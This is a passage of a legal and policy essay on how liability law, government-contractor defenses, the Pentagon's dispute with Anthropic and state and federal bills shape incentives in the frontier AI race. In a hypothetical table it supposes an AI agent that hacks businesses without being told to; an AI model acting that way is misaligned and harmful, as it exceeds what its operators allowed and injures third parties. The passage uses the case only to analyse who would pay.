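Hosts matter more because the newest models are so large. Kimi K3's weights are 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison. Holding them in memory takes 20 chips with 80 gigabytes each, so most people who want to use the model have to rent either access or hardware. But an attacker could rent computing power from a cloud company that never checks what its customers run, or use a host abroad. The hardware needed for a given capability also shrinks quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the best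 models from a year or less before. Host liability would therefore work best against misuse of the latest capabilities, and less well as those capabilities reach home computers.

Deployers are the easiest to find. If a hospital lets an agent built on Kimi schedule operations and the agent makes a dangerous mistake, the patient knows which hospital to sue, and the hospital owes its patients reasonable care wherever the model came from. The hospital can try to recover the money from its suppliers. Suing the deployer doesn't help people whom a criminal attacks with a private copy, because the criminal is the deployer. It also makes a small business pay for a fault it may have had no way to discover, while the developer that could have fixed the fault pays nothing.

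### Whether liability has changed where or how anyone releases models

There is no public evidence that fear of liability has led a frontier developer to publish its weights or move to another country. The incentive in the invented example is real, but developers also publish weights to attract users, benefit from improvements made by others and compete with better-known rivals. OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, three weeks before the Raine family sued it. OpenAI and Character.AI both responded to the chatbot suits by changing the services they host.

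Moonshot's cuts are not much evidence about liability either. The company gave misuse as its reason, but it also had governments to consider. A week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for writing malware and finding software flaws, and in July the White House had accused Moonshot of using banned chips. Any of these could explain the decision even if lawsuits played no part.

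The evidence on moving abroad is just as thin. The studies of companies that relocated concern pollution rules, and the leading Chinese laboratories began in China rather than moving there to avoid American courts. It would be more informative if a developer switched from hosted to open release soon after losing a large case, especially if its internal documents compared the legal risks of the two. It would also be more informative if several developers made that switch in a state that had just adopted strict liability, while their competitors elsewhere did not. Gan's result that open release could slow the race would not be reassuring in either case, because it leaves out misuse.

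## Government contractors and the national-security case for immunity

A developer can also reduce its liability by working for the federal government. Victims usually cannot sue the government over its policy decisions, and courts sometimes extend that protection to companies that carry them out. In 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The protection available to such contractors is much weaker than broad immunity, which would leave several leaders of the race with little to lose in court. The Supreme Court narrowed that protection further in 2026.

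### Doing what the government asked

In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River for the government, and the work washed away part of the neighbours' land. The Supreme Court held that the contractor was not liable for carrying out work the government had validly authorised. A contractor that exceeds its authority loses this protection.

*Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) applied similar reasoning to equipment. A Marine pilot drowned after his helicopter crashed during a training exercise. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, but the military contract required it to open outward. Nobody can sue the government for choosing a design, and the Court thought that suits against manufacturers would make the government pay for the same choice through higher prices. It created what lawyers call the government contractor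 defense, which blocks a claim over a design if three conditions hold:

- The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
- The equipment conformed to them.
- The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) repeated in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* that, under *Boyle*, the defense generally does not cover a stock model or a defect that the specifications did not address. If the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only its cooling capacity, the manufacturer can meet the contract and still add a safety feature that state law requires, so it can be liable for leaving the feature out.

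The third condition discourages suppliers from hiding what they know. But it covers only known dangers, so a developer that avoids testing has nothing to report and can keep its immunity. According to Ramakrishnan, ordinary tort law already gives developers an incentive not to investigate, and this limit strengthens it.

### Agent Orange

The Agent Orange litigation shows how many claims the defense can block. American forces sprayed millions of gallons of this herbicide over Vietnam in the 1960s. Dow, Monsanto and other companies made it under government contracts, and it contained dioxin, a toxic by-product. Veterans sued, and in 1984 the companies settled for $180 million. About 52,000 veterans or their survivors received roughly $3,800 each on average.

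Four years after the settlement, *Boyle* gave the manufacturers a much stronger defence. Veterans who became ill too late to share in the money brought new suits, and in 2008 a federal appeals court in New York ruled against them. The military had not asked for dioxin, but it had kept ordering the same product after learning of the danger, and the judges treated this as equivalent to approving a specification. They also found that the companies had not withheld a danger they had a duty to report. On the same day, the court rejected Vietnamese victims' claims under international law.

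Like dioxin, many faults in AI models come from the production process without anyone ordering them. If the military tests a model, learns that it sometimes misreads satellite images and then buys more of it, the developer could argue that the government accepted the fault. The argument would be weaker for a fault that appeared only after deployment, because the government would not have known about it when it ordered the model.

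### Two rulings in 2026

*Hencely* concerned a 2016 suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The bomber, Ahmad Nayeb, was a Taliban operative who worked on the base for a subcontractor of the military contractor Fluor. The blast killed five people and permanently disabled Winston Hencely, a 20-year-old soldier who had confronted Nayeb. An Army investigation found Fluor primarily responsible. Fluor's lax supervision had let Nayeb check out tools he used to make the bomb, and he went undetected for nearly an hour on the day of the attack.

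A federal appeals court had blocked Hencely's suit against Fluor under a rule that protected contractors working in combat under military command, even if they disobeyed their instructions. The Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in April 2026. Contractors have a defence when a suit challenges a government decision that they merely carried out. Fluor had to hire Afghans, but nobody had told it to leave them unsupervised. The case went back to the lower courts, where Hencely still has to prove his claims.

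Justice Alito argued in dissent that the Constitution leaves war entirely to the federal government. He expected Fluor to blame the military for letting Nayeb onto the base, demand sensitive documents and question commanders in front of a jury. A developer sued over an AI targeting error would probably do the same to the officers who used its system. The majority answered that Congress can grant immunity by statute, as it has for contractors in the atomic weapons testing programme.

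The year's other ruling affects when contractors can appeal. Immigration detainees sued the private prison company GEO over work that included jobs paying a dollar a day, and a trial judge rejected its *Yearsley* defence. In *The GEO Group, Inc. v. Menocal* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that GEO could not appeal the rejection until the case was over. Justice Kagan explained that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit", as quoted in Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable* (2026). A developer that loses this argument early must therefore hand over its internal documents, and perhaps go through a trial, before a higher court considers it. That raises the cost of fighting a claim and should make settlements more common.

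### Three kinds of government model

Courts have not yet applied these doctrines to a frontier model. The table shows how they would probably treat three kinds.

| Condition | Commercial model sold unchanged | Model altered to military specifications | Model trained at government direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precise specifications | Usually none | Yes, for the changes the military approved | Yes, for the data, goals and tests the agency chose |
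| Conformity | Too little to conform to | Yes, if the model does what the contract requires | The same, but harder to prove for rare behaviour |
| Warning about known dangers | Does not help without specifications | Must cover the dangers of the changes | The same, though the agency may know as much as the developer |
| *Yearsley* | Unlikely to apply | Covers only work the military directed | Covers the training the agency directed |
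| Likely protection | Almost none | Only for the approved changes | The most, but not for carelessness in doing the work |

The first two kinds already exist. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and found that it refused some prompts. If that version had given dangerously wrong health advice, Anthropic could not have blamed a government design.

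National security agencies use Claude Gov, a dedicated version of Claude. Unlike the commercial version, it cannot intervene when it detects harmful activity. It records risk scores, but Anthropic cannot see them. If someone suffered harm that an intervention would have prevented, Anthropic's defence would depend on whether the government had reviewed and approved the inability to intervene or had simply accepted what the company offered. The Pentagon and cloud companies test each new Claude model before anyone uses it in operations, which would help show that the government had conducted a real review.

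Conformity with a contract's specifications is difficult for systems that make occasional mistakes. Suppose a contract allows an image-recognition model to mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one at most once in 10,000 images. If the model errs once in 1,000, the developer loses the defense. If it errs once in 20,000 and one of those errors kills a driver, the model has still conformed, and the government arguably accepted that risk when it set the limit.

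A deadline would not normally protect a developer that rushed from liability. If the Pentagon asks for delivery in a month and the contract does not mention safety tests, the developer is in the position of the hypothetical air-conditioner manufacturer in Boyle v. United Technologies, whose contract did not conflict with a state-law duty to include a safety feature. The developer would have a much better defence if the contract told it to skip a particular test and it had warned the Pentagon what the test might find. Developers in a race therefore have a reason to ask the government to write their shortcuts into the contract.

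### What civilians could still sue over

Someone who loses their home because a benefits agency's chatbot gave wrong advice could sue the developer if the agency had bought a standard product. A hospital attacked with the ordinary commercial version of a model could also sue the developer, even if the military used a modified version. Careless security at the developer would normally fall outside both doctrines too. If thieves stole the weights of a military model because the developer had ignored the security rules in its contract, *Hencely* would support the victims' claims.

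Federal courts disagree about whether the *Boyle* defense covers products made for civilian agencies. The appeals court covering California, where most of the leading American developers are based, limits the defense to military equipment. The appeals court covering Pennsylvania has applied it to an ambulance built for a civilian agency. A developer that altered a model for the tax authority might therefore have the defense in Pennsylvania but not in California.

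People harmed by military operations abroad would have the weakest claims. If an officer orders a strike on the wrong house because an AI system recommended it, the developer can argue that the strike was the military's own decision. The survivors generally cannot sue the government, because federal law excludes claims that arise from wartime combat or in a foreign country. Even a claim that the developer had broken its contract could fail if the government withheld the evidence as a state secret.

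Contractors have less protection when they follow an unlawful order. *Yearsley* requires valid authority, and Bloomberg Government's *Justices Nix Fast Appeal in GEO $1-Per-Day Forced Labor Case* quotes the Court's statement that the doctrine "will never shield unlawful conduct". A developer that helped an agency illegally surveil Americans could not rely on the agency's instructions alone, though the people under surveillance would have to find out about it before they could sue.

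### Protection by statute or contract

Congress has created other kinds of protection, and they differ in who bears the loss.

| Law | Protection | Who bears the loss | Use for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Bars damages for complying with an order under the Act | The victim | The government has demanded information and threatened an order, but has issued no publicly known production order |
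| Public Law 85-804 | Lets agencies promise to cover losses from unusually hazardous work | The government | No publicly known case |
| SAFETY Act | Limits liability for approved anti-terrorism technology | The developer's insurer up to a cap, then the victim | Approvals for narrow security products, but no publicly known one for a general-purpose model |

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to let presidents make companies put defence orders first. The Act protects a company from liability for damages that result "directly or indirectly" from complying, but courts have not settled whether this covers injuries to third parties or only broken contracts with other customers. President Biden issued an executive order in 2023 that used the Act to make developers report on their most powerful models, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Complying with such a reporting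 requirement would hardly protect a developer from liability if its model later hurt someone.

Public Law 85-804, passed in 1958, lets the government promise to repay a contractor for damages, while victims can still sue the contractor and collect. A senior official has to approve the promise, and it does not cover wilful misconduct by the company's top managers. The Army used the law in 1998 to cover the maker of its anthrax vaccine.

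Contractors who want the government to repay their liability costs need to obtain that promise in advance. After the Agent Orange settlement, two manufacturers that had produced the herbicide under the Defense Production Act asked the government to repay what they had spent. The Supreme Court ruled against them in *Hercules v. United States* (1996), because the Act gives contractors a defence against claims but no right to repayment. The manufacturers had settled before *Boyle* was decided, so they had paid to settle claims that they might later have defeated.

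The SAFETY Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the September 11 attacks, rules out punitive damages and caps a company's liability at an amount of insurance that the Department of Homeland Security sets. Companies that receive a further level of approval are presumed to qualify for the government contractor defense, even for sales to private customers. The department has approved software that uses AI to spot guns in security camera footage.

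These protections apply only if the Secretary of Homeland Security decides that an act of terrorism occurred. After a gunman killed dozens of people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM sued more than a thousand victims, arguing that its security contractor's approval under the Act protected MGM too. MGM later settled for up to $800 million, so no court ruled on the argument. The Act would not protect a developer whose chatbot harmed a teenager or whose agent deleted a company's records by mistake.

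### Whether rivalry with China justifies immunity

The national-security case for immunity is that American courts can rarely make Chinese developers pay damages, so liability might delay only American companies and let China's armed forces get a dangerous capability first. The extension of Tan's model gives this argument some support, since a rival beyond the court's reach can win the race. A developer also receives only part of the benefit when its work makes the country safer, so it may refuse work the public wants done. Alito's concern about military secrets is another reason to keep such cases away from juries. Supporters of federal bills that would displace state AI laws more widely also cite the rivalry with China.

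The obvious objection to immunity is that it removes a reason for developers to take care. The government could instead leave them liable and pay them for taking on the risk. Suppose a $5 million precaution cuts the chance of a $1 billion accident from 2% to 1%, and the developer could pay the full damages. A liable developer should expect to spend $15 million on the precaution and damages together, compared with $20 million in damages if it takes no precaution. An immune developer would save $5 million by skipping the precaution.

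| Arrangement | With the precaution | Without it | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability | $15 million | $20 million | Yes |
| Immunity | $5 million | $0 | No |
| Government repays everything | $5 million | $0 | No |
| Government repays losses above $600 million | $11 million | $12 million | Yes |

Under full liability, the Pentagon could raise the contract price by $15 million to cover the developer's costs. Immunity would save it that money, but victims' expected losses would then be $20 million, leaving the country $5 million worse off. This answers the argument in *Boyle* about higher prices, because the higher price reflects the cost of the risk, and a safer developer can charge less.

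When a catastrophe causes more damage than a developer can pay for, there is a good case for the government to cover only the excess. The developer would be no less careful, and victims would be more likely to be paid. Full immunity would make the developer less careful and victims less likely to be paid.

In a race, time matters more to a developer than money, and money cannot replace lost time. A precaution that delayed all of a developer's work by three months could use up most of the American lead over the best Chinese open-weight model. But delaying one military product need not hold up the developer's research or other releases, and the Pentagon, as the customer, can decide whether the wait is worthwhile.

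There is also little sign that fear of lawsuits has kept American developers away from military work. Four leading companies signed agreements in 2025 without any publicly known promise of immunity. The case for protection would be stronger if every developer had refused an urgent project because of the legal risk, but Public Law 85-804 already exists for that situation. Broad immunity might also persuade China that the United States had chosen speed over safety. If the race is a trust dilemma, as Katzke and Futerman argue, that belief would make China less likely to show restraint.

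### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The government can also push developers to drop safety limits, as its dispute with Anthropic shows. Anthropic's terms for the military had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic depended on the Pentagon's promise to respect these limits, because it cannot see how the Pentagon uses a deployed model or shut the model down. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials Claude was not reliable enough for either use.

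On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it. He added that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised such concerns. Here a customer was making the substitution argument, and he was at least partly right, since OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater".

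Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth banned military contractors from doing business with the company. Lawfare reported that the administration had apparently dropped the idea of using the Defense Production Act. If the administration had used the act, Anthropic might have been better protected from lawsuits than a company that agreed voluntarily, because it could have argued that it was complying with an order.

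Agreeing to "all lawful uses" would probably not have met *Boyle*'s first condition, since a broad permission does not specify a design. Amodei's emails about the model's weaknesses would have helped meet the third condition. A developer that gives in to such pressure without a more precise order could therefore lose control over how the military uses its model and still be liable for some of the resulting harm.

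The agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or $25 million a quarter, about 0.15% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. But the company presented unrebutted evidence that reinstating the ban would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Expected damages from military uses, where many victims could not sue, are unlikely to outweigh a loss of that size.

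The Pentagon's supporters see the dispute as being about who controls the armed forces. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a company can decline the government's business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty for operations. That is a fair reason to choose another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon switch. But it does not justify requiring companies with unrelated military contracts to stop using Claude.

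The courts have split over the supply chain label, which the Pentagon applied under two different statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and blocked the president's order, Hegseth's wider ban and the label under one of the statutes. The government's appeal from her earlier, temporary order was still pending in October. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other statute, 2–1. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the majority thought it was Hegseth's responsibility to weigh the risks of new technology. The dissenting judge disagreed about what counts as a supply chain risk. The industry group CCIA objected in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the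 Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves other contractors uncertain about what they may do.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the court probably will, because it has overturned rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Unless it overturns this ruling too, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the second statute covers, and other developers negotiating safety limits have to plan for the possibility of the same treatment.

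## Bills and proposals tested against the race problem

Legislators, unlike a judge in a single lawsuit or a customer like the Pentagon, can change the rules for every developer at once. To work in a race, a liability law needs to bind all the serious rivals, specify who pays, cover open-weight and foreign developers, and put enough money at risk to matter compared with the reward for winning. None of the American texts in the table does all of this, and only Illinois SB 315 has become law.

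| Text | Rivals it binds | Who pays | Open-weight and foreign developers | Money at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARCH Act (model state bill) | Developers above a computing threshold | The developer, if victims can identify the model | Covered, but victims may be unable to collect | The whole loss, up to the developer's assets |
| Illinois SB 3444 | None, since it relieves developers of liability | Mostly the victims | Shielded too | Almost nothing for the disasters it covers |
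| Illinois SB 315 | Developers above a computing threshold, with extra duties for large ones | The developer pays fines to the state | Covered on the same terms | Up to $3 million per violation |
| AI LEAD Act (federal bill) | Developers of AI systems generally | The developer, and sometimes the deployer | Foreign developers must name a US agent | Damages, up to the developer's assets |
| Great American AI Act (federal draft) | Large developers, through federal audits | Left to existing tort law | No new way to collect damages | Damages under existing law |

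### Strict liability for catastrophes

The ARCH Act is a model bill that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, wrote for states to adopt. It would make a frontier developer strictly liable if its model killed at least 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or did more than $1 billion of property damage. The institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI with blasting and storing explosives, which are dangerous even when done carefully. It also argues that victims cannot prove carelessness when only a few laboratories have the evidence.

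Deaths within twelve months count towards the threshold even if they happen in separate incidents. If a chatbot caused a hundred suicides in a year, its developer could therefore be strictly liable for all of them. But the threshold would treat rivals of different sizes unequally. If two chatbots each cause one death a year for every 10 million users, a developer with a billion users causes 100 deaths and reaches the threshold, while one with 100 million users causes ten and does not. The smaller developer would still face ordinary tort claims, which the Act leaves in place.

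The bill covers only companies that have conducted a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. It puts that number in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic wrote in December 2026 that the company had used fewer operations than that to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier.

The bill applies the computing threshold to the developer, which must have made one run of that size and must also control a model capable of catastrophe. A single large run would therefore bring all of Anthropic's dangerous models under the Act, however little computing power each one took. The Future of Life Institute's summary instead applies the threshold to each model, which would exempt most of those Claude models.

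The ARCH Act would not cover a rival that had never made a run of 10²⁶ operations. If the computing power needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, then two years later a developer could match a model trained at that threshold with about 10²⁵ operations. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a companion bill, avoids this problem by covering anyone who either has made a 10²⁶ run or controls a frontier model. Adding the second condition would improve the ARCH Act. Courts could easily apply this capability test after a disaster, because causing a catastrophe would show that the model was capable of it. Small developers would have more trouble knowing in advance whether the law covered them.

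### One model's lineage

The Act makes developers jointly liable only if they belong to the same "chain of development". The chain can include the company that built the original model, any frontier developer that substantially retrained it, and any that released the weights. Competing with OpenAI would not make Google liable for a disaster that OpenAI's model caused.

Suppose an attacker uses an AI model to shut down a power grid, and investigators suspect three developers but cannot tell whose model it was. Each developer is strictly liable for its own model, but the victims cannot prove which developer is liable, so they would have to ask a court to extend *Summers* or the DES decisions.

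The companion bill would require developers to keep logs and test results for six years. A court could hold missing records against a developer, but only when deciding whether a model was defective. Legislators could extend the rule to deciding whose model caused the damage.

The chain also includes developers whose models others have distilled. If a Chinese laboratory trained a model on Claude's answers and that model caused a catastrophe, Anthropic might owe the entire loss, even if it had tried to prevent the copying. Anthropic could ask the laboratory to contribute but might never collect. A jury could also decide that Anthropic's part was too remote to make it liable. Until courts settled the question, American developers would have another reason to stop rivals from distilling their models. Doing so would also help them keep their lead.

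Joint liability might matter less for fine-tuning. Most companies that fine-tune models have never done a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so the Act exempts them, along with independent hosts and deployers. The original developer would usually be the only defendant under the Act, so shared liability would not dilute its incentive. It could not escape liability by making its customers promise to cover its damages, or by moving a project into a subsidiary while keeping day-to-day control. But someone who stripped the safeguards from a model would be subject only to ordinary law.

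The Act would make developers of open-weight models strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes in the five years after release, including those caused by altered versions. This should defeat the argument, which succeeded in the case of the moulding machine with the cut safety gate, that a maker is not liable once someone else has altered its product. Five years is also much longer than the few months by which open models trail closed ones. However, the Act would not make attacks that use published weights easier to trace.

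A state's version would apply if the harm affected the state or its residents, or if people there could buy or access the model. One large state could therefore write a rule that covers almost every developer in the world, although its courts would still need jurisdiction over each one. The Act does not require insurance or a deposit, and it caps most civil penalties at $5 million per violation. A developer that was nearly insolvent, or whose assets were all abroad, could lose little more than it can now.

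### The shield that OpenAI backed

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced Illinois SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. The bill would protect developers from liability when a frontier model killed or seriously injured at least 100 people or did at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI that did something criminal without meaningful human intervention. To qualify, a developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It must also have published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a report on the model.

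The next table shows what a developer would owe if its AI agent hacked businesses without being told to, assuming that victims can prove causation and that the developer has published the required documents and was not reckless.

| Rule and developer | $900 million loss | $1.1 billion loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, careless developer | $900 million | $1.1 billion |
| Ordinary negligence, careful developer | $0 | $0 |
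| ARCH Act, careful developer | $0 | $1.1 billion |
| SB 3444, careless developer | $900 million | $0 |

Under SB 3444, a careless developer that spent money to limit the damage to $900 million would lose $900 million as a result, on top of what it spent. Liability under the ARCH Act also changes sharply at the same damage threshold, but there the developer saves money by keeping the damage below it.

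Excusing developers from liability when they meet a standard encourages only the care that the standard requires, and under SB 3444 each developer would write its own protocol. A company could qualify by writing an undemanding protocol and following it. A developer that knew of a serious danger and released the model anyway to beat a rival might still be liable under the exception for recklessness. But if liability depends on what a developer knew, developers have a reason not to look for dangers, which Ramakrishnan already considers a weakness of tort law.

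OpenAI testified in support of the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* described this as a shift from resisting strict bills to promoting a permissive one. OpenAI argued that the approach would reduce serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology, according to *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026). Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Weil objected that developers would get nearly total protection in return for a very weak requirement. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the law on highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove.

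There is a reasonable case for consistent state rules, because developers can then spend less on lawyers and their rivals face the same duties. But common reporting rules do not require a liability shield, and OpenAI soon stopped defending it. Miller (2026), in *It's just a bill*, quotes testimony from May in which OpenAI's Caitlin Niedermeyer wrote that the company did not support the safe harbour. She explained that OpenAI had backed the bill because it contributed to a common national approach, and that some people had taken the company's silence on liability as an endorsement. SB 3444 then missed its deadline. The Senate sent it back to the Assignments committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026).

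### The law that Illinois passed instead

Anthropic had backed SB 3261, from Senator Mary Edly-Allen. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026) would have required developers to publish and follow a plan for public safety and child protection, and large developers to undergo outside audits. Cutinello reported that it would apply to frontier developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue and chatbot companies with at least $25 million. Munis reported that developers would also have been liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. This liability would have given chatbot companies a real incentive, but it would have done less about catastrophes, for which the bill relied mainly on plans, audits and incident reports.

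FastDemocracy's *SB 3261* (2026) lists no votes on the bill, whose deadline was last extended on May 15. By then Edly-Allen was moving a version of it through the legislature as SB 315, which OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

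The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework and undergo independent audits every year from 2028. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic earned that much about every 23 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Victims cannot sue under the law, but they can still bring ordinary tort claims and might use a bad audit as evidence.

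It also defines a frontier model only by computing power, with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 apparently fall outside that definition, so Anthropic might not have to file the reports the law requires before a frontier model is released. The problem is worse than in the ARCH Act, which covers a developer's other models once the developer has done one large run.

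MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that California and New York have nearly identical laws, also without a private right to sue, and that OpenAI calls this route to a national standard "reverse federalism". The three laws are good at giving large rivals the same duties. OpenAI and Anthropic supported SB 315, which is some evidence that they will accept binding rules, but it does not show whether they would accept a penalty large enough to delay a release.

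### Federal liability and foreign developers

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. According to PolicySoup's *S. 2937 (119th) Bill Overview*, the bill would treat AI systems as products and make developers liable for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken promises about safety. It would also make them strictly liable for unreasonably dangerous systems. The bill was still in the Senate Judiciary Committee in June 2026.

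The AI LEAD Act would address the race problem mainly by requiring foreign developers to appoint an American agent to receive lawsuits before they make a system available in the United States, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*. A Texas clinic suing the Chinese developer Moonshot could then serve the lawsuit on that agent instead of going through the slow treaty process in China.

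The Act would also let victims sue under federal law, so a company that sold to Americans nationwide could not avoid a lawsuit by showing that it had targeted no particular state. Neither rule would bring any money into the United States. A company that had no American business and only posted weights could also ignore the requirement, unless the government tried to block the downloads.

The treatment of deployers may do more to ease the race problem. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that a deployer liable for altering or misusing a system can ask to be dismissed from the case if the developer is available and solvent. A hospital that modifies a model therefore has a reason to choose one whose developer can pay. If enough customers chose this way, developers would compete partly on their ability to cover damages, though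 this would not influence criminals with private copies.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's office put similar provisions, including registration of foreign developers, into a larger draft in 2026. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat proposed another draft in October to make it easier for victims to sue.

### What federal law would displace

A federal law could bind American rivals more evenly than fifty state laws, but it could also preempt the state tort law that most victims rely on. The AI LEAD Act would preempt only state laws that conflict with it, and states could still enact stronger protections.

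The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on June 4, 2026, goes further and would bar state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a document from Trahan's office describes the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized" and says state attorneys general could still enforce the new federal standards.

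McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) points out that the draft leaves in place common-law remedies, general state laws, and laws on how companies deploy and distribute AI, so ordinary lawsuits would survive. The ARCH Act is harder to classify. It looks like a law about development because it applies only to frontier AI and declares developing it abnormally dangerous. But a developer would pay only after a catastrophe, and the Act places its rule within the state's common law. If a court struck down the statute, a judge in the same state might still reach the same result through the common law.

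The draft would also require audits twice a year by licensed private organizations and, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, give those organizations a liability shield. Developers would remain liable. An auditor that would not owe damages for approving a dangerous model has less reason to be strict, though few might take on the work without protection. LawAI, a legal research group, thinks Congress should not pass the draft as it stands but would welcome a version that displaced fewer state laws and gave federal officials stronger powers.

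Senators have discussed a more direct way to slow a race. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, recounts a Reuters report that John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care and let the government block the release of unsafe models. Developers could challenge a decision in court. If officials held every American company to the same standard, none could gain an advantage by releasing a model that failed it. The bill would override state AI laws, but its effect on tort claims was unknown because nobody had published its text by mid-September. A duty of care that only the government could enforce would not increase the damages a developer expected to pay.

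### Punitive damages for a catastrophe that did not happen

The ARCH Act imposes strict liability for harms that may be too large for anyone to pay for. Weil's proposal would impose punitive damages earlier, after an accident that is small enough for the developer to survive but reveals a risk of something much worse. The damages would equal the expected loss from the uninsurable catastrophe divided by the probability of a smaller accident that reaches court.

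Suppose a system has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, an expected loss of $1 billion. If it also has a 10% chance of causing a $50 million accident, under the proposal a court would award $10 billion in punitive damages after that accident. On average, the developer would then pay for the full risk while it still had the assets to do so. If the smaller accident had only a 1% chance, the award would have to be $100 billion, which could bankrupt many developers. The proposal therefore works badly when near misses are unlikely.

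Making developers pay for catastrophic risk when smaller accidents occur has a clear advantage in a race over waiting for the catastrophe. A chief executive who dismisses a remote disaster might still worry about a 10% chance of losing $10 billion before the race is over. But courts would have to estimate the chance of an event that had never happened. If they used a standard figure instead, developers could reduce the damages they owe by fixing the faults that cause small accidents without addressing the larger danger.

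The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. An award of $10 billion would be 200 times the compensation, far above the single-digit multiples the Supreme Court normally allows. At nine times, the punitive damages would be $450 million, and the developer would expect to pay $45 million for a risk valued at $1 billion. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court also ruled that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a company directly for harming people outside the case. The award Weil proposes would be based almost entirely on danger to such people. A state legislature could remove the usual requirement of malice or recklessness, but not these constitutional limits. Weil has worked with legislators in New York and Rhode Island on other bills to increase developers' liability, according to Munis.

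### Conditions on entering the market

Governments could instead require developers to put up money before selling anything. Tan's bond is one version. Another would bar developers from doing business unless they joined the shared residual liability pool that Friedman proposed in Lawfare. The ARCH Act contains no such requirement, and the AI LEAD Act's table of contents lists none.

The foreign developer in the earlier example has $50 million of American assets and an American market worth $200 million to it. If it had to deposit a $1 billion bond before selling, it would have $1.25 billion to lose instead of $250 million, and victims could collect without help from a Chinese court. If tying up the money cost 5%, or $50 million, the developer would still gain by entering unless it privately put the chance of forfeiting the bond above 15%, in which case it would stay out.

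Financing a $5 billion bond would cost $250 million, more than the market is worth, so even a careful developer would leave. It could still publish its weights for Americans to download, so setting the bond too high could replace a monitored service with copies that nobody controls. The same bond would be a small burden for Google but could exclude an American start-up, so regulators would need to scale it to the danger of the system or let insurers post it.

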